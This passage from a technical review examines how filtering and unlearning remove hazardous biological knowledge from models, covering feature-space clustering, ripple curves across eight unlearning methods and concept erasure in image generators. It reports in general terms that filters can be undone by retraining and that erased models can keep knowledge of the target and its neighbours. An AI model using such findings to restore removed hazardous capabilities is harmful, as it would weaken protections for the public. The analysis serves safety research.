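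GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them, and that language models can help people undo it. If so, the expertise needed for retraining may become less of a barrier.

### What a filter does with adjacent concepts

A filter works on texts or sequences, so it doesn't depend on where the finished model represents a concept. A filter that removed only texts about anthrax would leave in other texts about smallpox, whether the model's directions for the two coincided or were perpendicular. Whoever writes the filter therefore has to list the hazardous adjacent concepts, as with unlearning, but has to do it before the model exists.

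In their protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues used nested filters, from one that removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. When a filter removed only some viral families, the effect in a 650-million-parameter model was largely limited to those families. A narrow filter would therefore spare benign neighbours, along with any hazardous ones that nobody listed.

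The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but the loss on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The wide filter looks worthwhile in this case, but text may be different. A filter that removed all virology from a language model's training data would also remove much of what a vaccine researcher wants to ask about.

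Training on permitted data can also partly make up for what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any extra training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear difference remained. On a separate set of viral measurements, the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap.

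The standard for full erasure therefore depends on whether the comparison model was trained on related concepts. One model that never learned about anthrax might have been trained on the rest of microbiology, and another on none of it. The first could probably infer some of the missing material and learn the rest faster. A model with anthrax erased might be as hard to retrain on it as the first but much easier than the second, so the erasure would count as complete by the first comparison but not by the second.

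## Are related concepts neighbours in feature space?

However complete erasure is defined, an erasure aimed at one pathogen is more likely to affect another if the model represents the two close together. Researchers have strong evidence that models group related concepts, but they have also found features whose nearest neighbours are unrelated. They disagree partly about what counts as a neighbour.

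### Four kinds of neighbour

Most studies treat two sparse-autoencoder features as neighbours if their decoder directions have high cosine similarity. Some compare whole activations, so two texts are neighbours if the model produces similar activations for them, whichever features are active. Others treat two features as neighbours if they fire on the same passages, or if their written descriptions are similar.

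These measures can easily disagree. Features for anthrax and for postal letters might both fire on articles about the attacks of 2001, though their descriptions would differ. Features for Monday and Thursday have similar descriptions, but a sentence about one often doesn't mention the other.

A common measure of firing together is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

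φ = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of passages on which each feature fires, and p_AB is the share on which both fire. If each fires on 10% of passages, both would fire on 1% by chance, which gives φ = 0. If both fire on 5%, φ is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine direction with use. They measure how much two features interact by the product

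I = ρ · π · M,

where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is how often both fire, and M is the average product of their strengths when they do. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5 and fire together on one token in a thousand, with an average product of 4. They score 0.002, and so do two features with a cosine of 0.02 that fire together on one token in ten with an average product of 1. If two features never fire together, they score zero however close their directions are. An erasure can still affect both, because projecting out one direction shortens the other by the 1 − r² rule whether or not they ever fire together.

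### Evidence that related features cluster

The idea that features form neighbourhoods goes back to Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's researchers drew two-dimensional maps of their features and noticed that related ones lay together. In an earlier toy model of superposition, by contrast, the features were almost perpendicular to one another. A two-dimensional map of a space with thousands of dimensions can suggest groups, but it can't show how close their members are in the full space.

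Li, Michaud and colleagues measured whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. Using only these records, they sorted the features into "lobes", groups that tend to fire together. They then sorted the features by the cosines between their decoder directions and measured how closely the two groupings agreed. In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction.

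Both results are above chance, by 954 standard deviations in the first test and 74 in the second, so the pattern isn't luck. It may still be weak, because with thousands of features even a weak pattern is many standard deviations above chance.

The lobes are also very broad. When Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Virology presumably shares that last lobe with astronomy, so two concepts can be in the same lobe without being close in any useful sense. There is also some evidence at a finer scale, where features with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients, though the link was weaker in the model's first layer than in the middle.

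Some of the distance between concepts reflects things other than meaning. The same researchers looked for parallelograms such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, in which the step from country to capital should be the same for both pairs. In the first layer they found mostly distorted shapes, because the words there differed most in length. The parallelograms improved greatly once they removed length and similar distractions. The distance between the names of two pathogens could likewise partly reflect a difference in word length.

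The feature directions also vary far more along some axes than others, most of all in the middle layers. Two unrelated features will therefore typically have a larger cosine than the 1/√d expected for random directions in d dimensions. Comparing a cosine of 0.1 with the cosines of random pairs of features from the same dictionary shows whether it is high.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

The result that bears most directly on dangerous knowledge seems to show extreme clustering. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 55 categories of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions really occupy. Their answer is the smallest K for which

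(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

Each σ² measures how much of the directions' combined squared length lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes, and the values are ordered from largest to smallest. K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last.

If all 55 directions had the same length and the same cosine c with one another, the first axis would hold (1 + 54c)/55 of the total, which reaches 95% only when c is about 0.95. Taken at face value, a cosine that high means the model hardly distinguishes weapons from employment scams.

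The design offers a simpler explanation. Every probe separated ten prompts in its own category from the same ten harmless prompts. Call the average activation on the harmless prompts s, and write the average for category k as s + D + eₖ, where D is whatever sets all the harmful prompts apart from the harmless ones and eₖ is specific to the category. A probe for category k then points roughly along D + eₖ. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to D and to one another, the cosine between any two probes is

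c = |D|² / (|D|² + |e|²),

which is 0.95 when D is about 4.4 times as long as e. The categories' own parts could be entirely unrelated and the probes would still look almost identical. D might represent harmfulness, but it would also include any difference in style or length between the two sets of prompts. A probe that separated weapons from the other harmful categories would cancel D and show what is left.

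Other results in the same study suggest that the probes are not specific to their concepts. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out examples from the same data but 0.65 on other data. In Shah and colleagues' lists of the ten words that most strongly activated a probe, the list for weapons in layer 16 and the list for data theft in layer 19 shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

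New probes trained after the directions were removed still recognised the categories well, and removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests only from 89% to 91%. Both models in the study had also had instruction training, which usually teaches a model to refuse many unrelated kinds of request. That training could create a shared "harmful request" direction for topics that otherwise have little in common. Erasing along such a direction would affect how the model recognises a dangerous request more than what it knows about the subject.

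### Neighbours with nothing in common

The evidence against clustering comes partly from the same layer of the same model. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* took six features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and listed the features with the most similar decoder directions. Three of the six show how mixed the results were:

| Feature | Three of its nearest neighbours by direction |
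|---|---|
| People named Robert | Smoking and health; another feature for "Robert"; the word "once" |
| Quality and reliability | Approval; improvement; "best" or "optimal" |
| Conditional language and uncertainty | Medical procedures; inclusive language; disappointment |

The neighbours of "quality" are as expected, but those of "uncertainty" are not. When the researchers instead chose neighbours with similar written descriptions, the topics matched almost word for word.

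The neighbours by direction did, however, depend on similar amounts of text. To measure this, the researchers calculated how strongly each earlier token influences a feature, scaled these influences into shares p that add up to 1, and took the entropy H = −Σ p·log₂ p. A feature that depends on a single token scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on 32 tokens scores 5. The "Robert" feature scored 0.98, and its three neighbours scored between 1.0 and 1.8. The uncertainty feature scored 5.09. Directions in this layer therefore seem to separate features that respond to single words from features that respond to whole passages, regardless of topic. A feature for the word "anthrax" might lie nearer to a feature for some other word than to one that recognises a description of the disease.

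Six features from one small model are too few to establish how common such mismatches are, and the descriptions may be wrong because a language model wrote them. A feature's nearest neighbour among 16,000 may also be at a wide angle to it if almost all the features are close to perpendicular. The study is still compatible with the lobes, since features can divide broadly by type of text even when the few closest to any one of them are a mixture.

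Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a different problem in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. Bal wrote examples for 83 concepts from unrelated fields and looked for the closest direction to each in a published dictionary. Only seven had a good enough match. A handful of directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, and this happened in three separately built batches. If "anthrax" and "violin" both match the same direction, an evaluator who relies on nearest matches will call them neighbours even though the dictionary has no good direction for either.

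A dictionary entry can match a feature very closely and still never fire when the feature is present. In a toy network where Bal knew the true features, this happened with 2 of the 22 features that a well-trained dictionary had matched, and with 17 of 22 in a badly trained dictionary.

### One concept spread over several directions

A concept may have more than one direction in feature space. Larger dictionaries often replace one feature of a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A single feature for anthrax might become one for the disease in cattle, one for the 2001 letters and one for the heavy metal band. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a narrower feature fires instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose,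 2026) describes a feature for words that start with L that may not fire on "lion" because a feature for that word does. A general "pathogen" feature could fail to fire on anthrax for the same reason, which would hide a link that the model does have.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that a single direction is the wrong unit for many concepts. They looked at the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as one property varied, such as temperature, age, colour or day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, where nearby points had similar meanings. When they moved the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed gradually too.

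A dictionary can represent such a curve with a small group of features that all contribute to every point, or it can divide the curve into stretches and give each its own feature. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and each has its own feature. Measured from the centre, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. Features that belong to a single concept can thus point in nearly opposite directions. They also seldom fire together, because each covers different values, so a search for features that fire together would miss the connection too. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries use a messy mix of the two solutions. To recover the curves, they had to search for groups of features whose firing was strongly correlated or anticorrelated, because similar directions alone were not enough.

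These findings count against using dictionary features to measure closeness, but they partly support the idea that activations follow meaning. However, the clearest examples are quantities with a natural order. Pathogens have no obvious order, so it's unclear whether a model would arrange them on anything like a curve.

### Why words that occur together align

Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation of why features cluster at all. They used a setting simple enough for them to know the true features. A small network receives a list of which of the 10,000 most common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, compresses it to m numbers, and tries to reconstruct it. Its estimate for word i is

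f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other words.

Interference can help the network because words don't occur independently of one another. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7, its products with "December" and "winter" are both 0.3, and b is −0.3. In a text with all three words, the estimate for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, which is correct even though its own signal was too weak. In a text with only "December", the estimate is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is also correct. If words did occur independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep its directions nearly perpendicular and use a negative b to remove the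 remaining interference.

The trained network did something similar. In its training text, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" were next to those for the months they occur with. A text that lists every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the directions for months on opposite sides of the circle almost cancel out.

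The network relies on this more when it has to compress more tightly or is trained with weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A network that keeps every word's own signal near 1 needs about 10,000 directions of length 1, so its squared weights add up to about 10,000. If related words support one another, the squared weights of the best linear solution add up to only m. With m = 200, that is a fiftieth of the penalty. Word directions formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, names and sports, at m = 200 and weaker clusters at m = 800. The distinct clusters returned with weight decay.

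A three-word example shows why alignment fades as capacity grows. Suppose "anthrax" and "smallpox" each have a correlation of 0.5 with "outbreak", but occur with each other no more often than chance. If the words vary equally, the best linear compression gives these cosines:

| Numbers available | Anthrax and smallpox | Anthrax and outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

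With one number, the network can record only that a text is about disease, so all three words share a direction. With two, it can also distinguish the diseases. Their directions then point slightly away from each other, though both still align with the direction for "outbreak". With three, the three words have perpendicular directions. So two diseases that are related only by appearing in similar contexts can stop being aligned with each other while both are still aligned with those contexts.

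Different groups of words reach that point at different sizes. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed list, the months became nearly perpendicular while Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct less common words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" on its own, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the texts that contained it. The network might depend in the same way on the words that usually accompany the name of an obscure pathogen.

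Clustering depends on the number of concepts per dimension. Larger language models have more dimensions but also represent more concepts, so they don't necessarily have less clustering. The experiment used lists of words, not a language model, so it shows that co-occurrence can produce clusters like those in real models, but not that co-occurrence is their only cause.

Concepts can also end up close together because the model has to compute something from a property they share. Prieto and colleagues found this when they trained a small network to give the direction of one American city from another. No pair of cities occurred together more often than any other, but the network still arranged them as a map because it needed their coordinates to answer.

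### Shared text is different from shared danger

If features mostly follow co-occurrence, a hazardous concept's closest neighbours will be the topics people usually write about with it. For a pathogen, these include its symptoms, treatment, vaccine and animal hosts, and a developer would want the model to keep most of this knowledge. Another pathogen with similar potential for harm may belong to a separate literature, with different authors, hosts and laboratory methods.

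Whether knowledge is dangerous depends on what someone could do with it, which most texts don't mention. A paper on growing a bacterium safely reads much the same whether or not the bacterium would make a good weapon. Training can place two such bacteria close together in feature space if their papers share vocabulary, or if the model has to use a property they share, such as how they spread. Their status as biological threats brings them together only to the extent that the training texts list them as such. An erasure that spreads through feature space will therefore tend to damage benign concepts from the same papers before it reaches hazardous ones from other papers.

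### How far the answer depends on the dictionary

Almost all of this evidence on real models comes from sparse autoencoders, and two sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of them on identical data, changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, with cosines of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary on a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and after nine training runs about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still hadn't appeared in any of the others.

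Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. They included most of the features that fired least often, so features for research on obscure pathogens may also be unshared. One dictionary might have a feature for a particular toxin while another has none, so the distance from that toxin to ricin could be measured only in the first. Older designs were more consistent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in both runs, though with smaller dictionaries.

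The design of a dictionary also affects the angles between its features. Suppose two features with a cosine of 0.3 are active at strengths 2 and 1. Projecting the activations onto the first direction gives 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 instead of 2. If the autoencoder has to use the same vectors of length 1 for reading and writing, and can't subtract a constant, it can remove this error in general only by making the two directions perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams show that training pushes such a dictionary towards right angles between features that are active together. An autoencoder that can subtract a constant, rescale its readings or use separate vectors for reading and writing can correct the error without making the directions perpendicular.

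They confirmed this with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small research model. In the restricted versions, features that were often and strongly active together were close to perpendicular. In the freer versions, many of them were positively aligned, most of all where reading and writing were separate. Two researchers could therefore study the same activations and disagree about whether two related concepts are perpendicular or overlap. Nearly all the angles in the literature come from some such design, so an angle that holds across several designs is much better evidence than a precise figure from one.

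A high cosine similarity between two features may also mean that the dictionary lists one concept twice, rather than two related concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found dictionaries in which separate features have almost identical directions. The features that account for most of the activations were the most affected, and were also harder to interpret.

### Reading neurons directly

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying a model's neurons directly instead of using a learned dictionary. The neurons are the same whoever studies them, and they leave no unexplained remainder. They may also be easier to interpret than researchers used to think.

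Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs and found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference. They measured the neurons inside each feed-forward block, before the block combines them into its output. Earlier studies often used the combined outputs, which needed circuits about a hundred times larger. In a task that went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer. Neither result rules out that the same neurons respond to unrelated things in other texts.

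Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, that wouldn't directly show how far apart two concepts are, because each neuron is one coordinate of its layer and coordinates are perpendicular by definition. An evaluator would have to compare the directions in which the neurons write, or count how many neurons the two concepts share. If two concepts each used 40 neurons at equal strength and had 10 in common, the cosine between their patterns would be 10/40, or 0.25. This count doesn't depend on random initialization, as a learned dictionary does. But a single neuron can be active for many concepts if it responds to something as broad as "infectious disease". Neurons may also represent grammar and state capitals more cleanly than virology.

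### Which pairs are likely to be far apart

Overall, the evidence favours loose clustering, in which features group by the texts they come from and only indirectly by meaning. This suggests the following expectations, but they rest mainly on evidence about common words, dates and broad types of text, and pathogens might behave differently.

| Pair of concepts | Do they occur in the same texts? | Likely distance |
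|---|---|---|
| A pathogen and the vaccine against it | Very often | Close |
| Two famous pathogens | Sometimes, in textbooks and lists of threats | Uncertain |
| An obscure pathogen and its famous relative | Seldom | Far |
| A software flaw explained in English and the code that exploits it | Sometimes, but in different kinds of passage | Far |
| A biological weapon and a cyberattack | Seldom | Far, except along a general "harmful request" direction |

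The vaccine is the best-supported case of a close pair, because co-occurrence and shared vocabulary both favour closeness. Two famous pathogens also appear in similar contexts, which brings them together when the model has little capacity, but a model that often has to distinguish them may give them separate directions.

Few texts discuss an obscure pathogen, so a model may represent it mainly through general disease features, with no stable direction for the pathogen itself. In that case, "far" means only that its specific details are not near those of its famous relative. The general features of the two could still be very close, so an erasure might remove what they have in common and leave what is distinctive about the obscure one.

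The separation between code and prose is the most directly measured, since it was the first division that Li, Michaud and colleagues found. A developer can easily overlook it, because people see an explanation of an attack and a program that carries it out as the same dangerous knowledge.

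## How far does removing one concept reach?

If features group mainly by the texts they come from, erasing a pathogen should damage the model's knowledge of that pathogen's vaccine before it damages knowledge of an obscure related pathogen. Testing this requires questions about many concepts at many distances from the target. Rinberg and colleagues wrote such questions for hazardous biology.

### Eight ripple curves

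A language model named the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search system found the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles. The language model then extracted facts from each article and turned them into five multiple-choice questions. This produced 352,961 different questions, with about 2,700 at each step away from the seeds.

As a formula, the ripple curve for a target c is

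R(x) = E[U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) | d(c, c′) = x]

where U is accuracy on questions about concept c′, θ and θ′ are the weights before and after unlearning, and d is semantic distance. If average accuracy at distance 10 falls from 75% to 60%, for example, then R(10) is 0.15.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that Che and colleagues had released, which cover eight unlearning methods. With every method, the model lost the most accuracy on topics near the target, and with nearly every method, the loss shrank as topics got farther from it. With ELM, the loss shrank smoothly. RR and a projection method called PB&J caused almost no loss on distant topics, whereas gradient difference and TAR reduced accuracy at every distance.

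A loss that is the same at every distance is little evidence of reach. The gradient difference and TAR models also did very badly in Che and colleagues' conversation test, so much of their loss on distant topics is probably general damage. A better measure of reach is how much more a model loses near the target than far from it. If it loses 20 points on nearby topics and 15 on films and database software, only five of the 20 points are related to closeness.

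The researchers also tested each method at eight stages of unlearning. Accuracy fell steadily with RMU, while with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. Methods that removed more near the target also tended to remove more at distances of 50 and 500, so a developer who wants to remove more nearby usually has to accept more loss farther away.

To see whether the curves depend on the model, Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and a compressed version of Yi 34B. The four curves were nearly identical, which suggests that the ripple curve depends on the method and not the model. The evidence is good for ELM but thin for the other methods, because the researchers repeated RMU only on Zephyr and didn't repeat the other six at all. Models trained on similar text may also arrange these topics similarly, and an average over hundreds of seeds can hide differences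 on any one pathogen.

### The gap beside the target

The second finding is that the models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest neighbours. This is consistent with the first finding if the models lost a lot of performance on the benchmark questions themselves and much less across a wide range of surrounding topics, with the largest of these smaller losses near the target.

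Rinberg and colleagues' appendix shows this gap in a graph but doesn't give its size. Other results allow a rough estimate. In Che and colleagues' tests, RR lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 70% to 26%, a relative drop of 63%. One version of Rinberg and colleagues' paper reports a drop of more than 25% on the nearest neighbours for gradient difference and TAR, and describes the drop for RR as more moderate. RR therefore removed nearly all of the model's above-chance accuracy on the benchmark, but apparently only a modest part of its accuracy on the nearest neighbours.

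The size of the gap also depends on how one measures distance. It looks larger when topics are sorted by rank than by cosine similarity. Every topic has a first-ranked neighbour, however remote. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, that neighbour is an article on anthrax weaponization, but for Agent Orange it is the album, so the average at rank 1 mixes close topics with unrelated ones.

Rinberg and colleagues' main explanation is that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings but leaves the underlying concept in place. They also blame words with two meanings, such as "mole" in chemistry and zoology. They rule out a decline in question quality because crowd workers did about equally well at all distances. However, that check compares their questions only with one another, not with WMDP's.

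The two sets of questions differ in ways that could produce part of the gap. On an easier sample, workers who hadn't seen the underlying facts chose the right answer 47.6% of the time. The correct option is also B or C in 82% of the new questions, so a model that always chose C would score 44%. A model that had lost all of the relevant knowledge could therefore score high enough to seem to have kept some of it.

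The training texts may also matter. For RMU, Li and colleagues used scientific papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. Questions written from Wikipedia test the kind of fact that such a retain set protects. If the released models were trained on similar texts, some neighbours may have survived because the retain set protected them.

The new benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it includes 2,466 questions about the seed topics themselves. Rinberg and colleagues report that performance fell much less on these new questions than on WMDP's questions about the same topic. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences between the question sets, and less of it from the distance between the target and its neighbours. A model that passes the benchmark may therefore still know the target.

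### What a ripple curve leaves out

The distances in these curves come from a separate text-embedding model, not from the feature space of Llama or any other model tested. The curves can show that a model retained knowledge of rhinoviruses after unlearning influenza, but not whether the two concepts were far apart inside the model. They may have been close together while the erasure acted on something else. Rinberg and colleagues' definition allows any measure of distance, including one computed from the model's own activations, but they chose to leave the measure open.

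The curves also mix the effects of many targets, because the models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole. An article next to anthrax may also be the 400th neighbour of another seed, and its loss then counts at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. This probably makes the curves flatter than they would be if each article counted only at its distance from the nearest seed.

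The average also doesn't separate hazardous neighbours from benign ones. The articles closest to the one on the 2001 anthrax attacks include those on anthrax weaponization, the scientist Bruce Ivins and the 1995 bombings in France. An average loss of 20 points across these articles could mean that the model lost hazardous knowledge or that it lost benign historical knowledge.

No study seems to have measured semantic distance, internal geometry and the effect of an erasure together in a language model. Such a study could show whether hazardous concepts related to the erased one remain because they lie far from it in feature space. The closest evidence comes from image generators, where researchers have measured these three things separately.

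### Variants that escape and neighbours that don't

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* presents a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects. A prompt can give the object one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave out any of these, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. If a developer erases "car", "small red wooden car" should go too, but "bus" should stay.

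Six erasure methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 all removed both too little and too much. Before erasure, a classifier found the requested object in about 92% of images. Afterwards, it still found the object in 23 to 34% of images when the object should have been erased, and in only 53 to 67% when it should have been kept.

Both errors depended on distance from the target concept, which the researchers measured by counting changed attributes or by comparing prompts with CLIP, a model that matches text with images. Erasure was more likely to miss variants farther from the target and to damage benign concepts closer to it. For example, erasing "bird" left red birds intact, while erasing "blue couch" also removed blue chairs. Widening an erasure to include variants like red birds would not protect nearby concepts like blue chairs, and might remove more of them.

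Erasing a category hardly affected its members. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced a recognisable vehicle in 92 to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. Every method left seven of the eleven categories recognisable in more than 80% of images. This is probably because the methods edit the model's response to a word, and a prompt for a car need not contain "vehicle". Unlearning methods for language models might do better because they usually train on texts rather than names, but this result shows that erasing a broad category may not erase its members.

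The models still drew couches after the researchers erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, so the sequence of training can affect how far an erasure reaches, even when the developer has listed every variant to remove.

CLIP similarity is somewhat closer to the model's internal geometry here than the text embeddings were in the biology tests, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder. But it doesn't measure how concepts overlap in the layers that generate the image.

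### Overlap in the layers that draw the picture

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* measures that overlap directly. For each prompt, the researchers recorded one layer's activations halfway through image generation. They calculated an entanglement coefficient, κ, which is the share of the target's activations that lie close to an activation of at least one related concept. "Close" means within the median distance between the target's own activations. κ ranges from 0, when none of the target's activations are close to a related concept's, to 1, when all of them are.

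They derive a lower limit on the damage to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Here γ is the average distance that the activations of other concepts move, and ε is the highest remaining chance that any prompt produces the target. L is the most that a prompt's chance of producing the target can change per unit of movement in its activations. If a prompt used to produce a horse every time and now does so with probability at most ε, its activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse's region also belongs to other concepts, so according to the argument, their activations move too.

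The last step depends on erasure moving the activations of every prompt in the shared region, whichever animal it names, which is an assumption. Retraining could in principle treat "horse" and "donkey" prompts differently even if they produce similar activations at one layer. In practice, the movement does spread beyond the target concept. When the TRuST method erased "horse", activations for "horse" moved by 15.8 on average, those for related concepts by 8.8, and those for unrelated concepts by 3.1.

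The clearest results come from STEREO, a method that erases aggressively. The last column gives the share of related concepts that the model could still draw, relative to the original model:

| Erased concept | Entanglement κ | Average movement of related concepts | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7% |
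| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8% |

At equal erasure strength, the formula predicts that the minimum movement for "dog" is 0.89/0.27, or 3.3 times, that for "castle". The measured movement was 3.4 times as large. Castle had six related concepts and horse had seven, so the number of related concepts alone doesn't explain the difference. Palaces and fortresses are close to castles in meaning but share less of the castle's region in this model.

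Even so, erasing "castle" with STEREO destroyed two-thirds of the related concepts, so low overlap doesn't guarantee that related concepts will survive. The link between overlap and preservation was also weaker in a second group of five targets, whose overlap ranged from 0.37 (snake) to 0.83 (car). Averaged over four methods, preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap increased, and no individual method showed a significant correlation. The choice of method mattered more, with average preservation ranging from 18.0% to 88.6% across thirteen methods. No method combined more than 90% erasure with more than 80% preservation.

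The formula has the opposite significance for hazardous neighbours. It guarantees that a thorough erasure moves the activations of concepts that overlap with the target, but it guarantees little when κ is small. Moving a concept's activations doesn't necessarily remove the concept, so a large κ makes it more likely that hazardous related concepts are removed but doesn't show that they have been.

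Overlap can also change while meaning stays the same, so no single number describes how far apart "castle" and "palace" are. The coefficient for "castle" was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later model. Within the older model, it rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured it at an earlier step of image generation. The ranking of concepts, however, was fairly stable across steps and layers.

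Results from a third image model, FLUX, suggest that damage can spread even between concepts that aren't close in the text encoder. FLUX's encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the five original targets. Erasing dogs, cats or castles with ESD still cut preservation of related concepts to 36–41%, while unrelated concepts stayed at 95% or more. Something later in the model must connect the related concepts to the erased one, but the researchers could not reliably measure overlap there. They tested only objects, so styles, people and harmful content might behave differently.

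Shared weights may explain the connection. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, introduced TRuST, which searches for the weights that matter most to a concept. They call these concept neurons, although each is a single weight in the layers that connect text to image. A weight qualifies if the effect of a small change to it on how well the picture matches the concept's name is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

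Mansi and colleagues warn that suppressing weights shared by many concepts can make a model forget those concepts too, so they add a training term that protects ordinary images. Which weights are important also changes after every training step, so TRuST identifies them again each time. A map of shared weights made before an erasure would soon be out of date. The warning is plausible, but counting the weights that related concepts share would provide stronger evidence.

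### Why training spreads where projection would not

Projecting out a direction affects another concept only to the extent that the direction aligns with that concept's direction. Training has a wider effect because it changes weights, which act on everything in the activations, including parts unrelated to the target concept.

A single layer is enough to show the difference. The layer multiplies its input activations a by a matrix W. Let g be the direction in which the layer's output has to move to make the unwanted answer less likely. A training step of size η then changes the matrix by

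ΔW = η · g · aᵀ

For a different input b, this changes the output by

ΔW · b = η · (a·b) · g

The effect on b therefore depends on how similar the whole activations are, not on the angle between two feature directions. Suppose a is the sum of a shared part s and a part f specific to France, and b is the sum of s and a part e specific to Spain. Let s have length 3 and f and e each have length 1, with all three perpendicular. Then a·a is 10 and a·b is 9, so the step changes the output for Spain 90% as much as for France. Projecting out f would leave b unchanged, because f is perpendicular to both s and e.

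Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this spread in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They calculated the weight change that would make the model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and compared it with the changes for other statements. Its cosine similarity to the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84. This similarity is the basis for the claim that unlearning the first fact weakens the second 84% as strongly.

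The 84% is a prediction about a small step, and not a measured fall in accuracy. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two facts over all the weights, a small step that makes the first less likely affects the second by

(g₁·g₂) / (g₁·g₁) = cos(g₁, g₂) · |g₂|/|g₁|

relative to its effect on the first. This equals the cosine only when the two gradients have the same length, and the ratio can change over many steps.

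For a single layer and a single word, the cosine equals the cosine between the input activations multiplied by the cosine between the directions in which the output has to move. If both were 0.9, as they might be for two similar questions, the product would be 0.81. Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts, and gradients somewhat less so. Training can make "Paris" less likely in many ways without removing the fact. For example, it could damage the model's representation of what "capital" means, or of the kind of word that follows "is", and either change would affect Madrid too.

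Their other comparisons separate meaning from shared processing more sharply:

| Statement compared with "The capital of France is Paris" | Similarity of weight changes |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The same fact about France, in German | 54% |
| The same fact, in Spanish | 48% |
| The same fact, in Russian | 16% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
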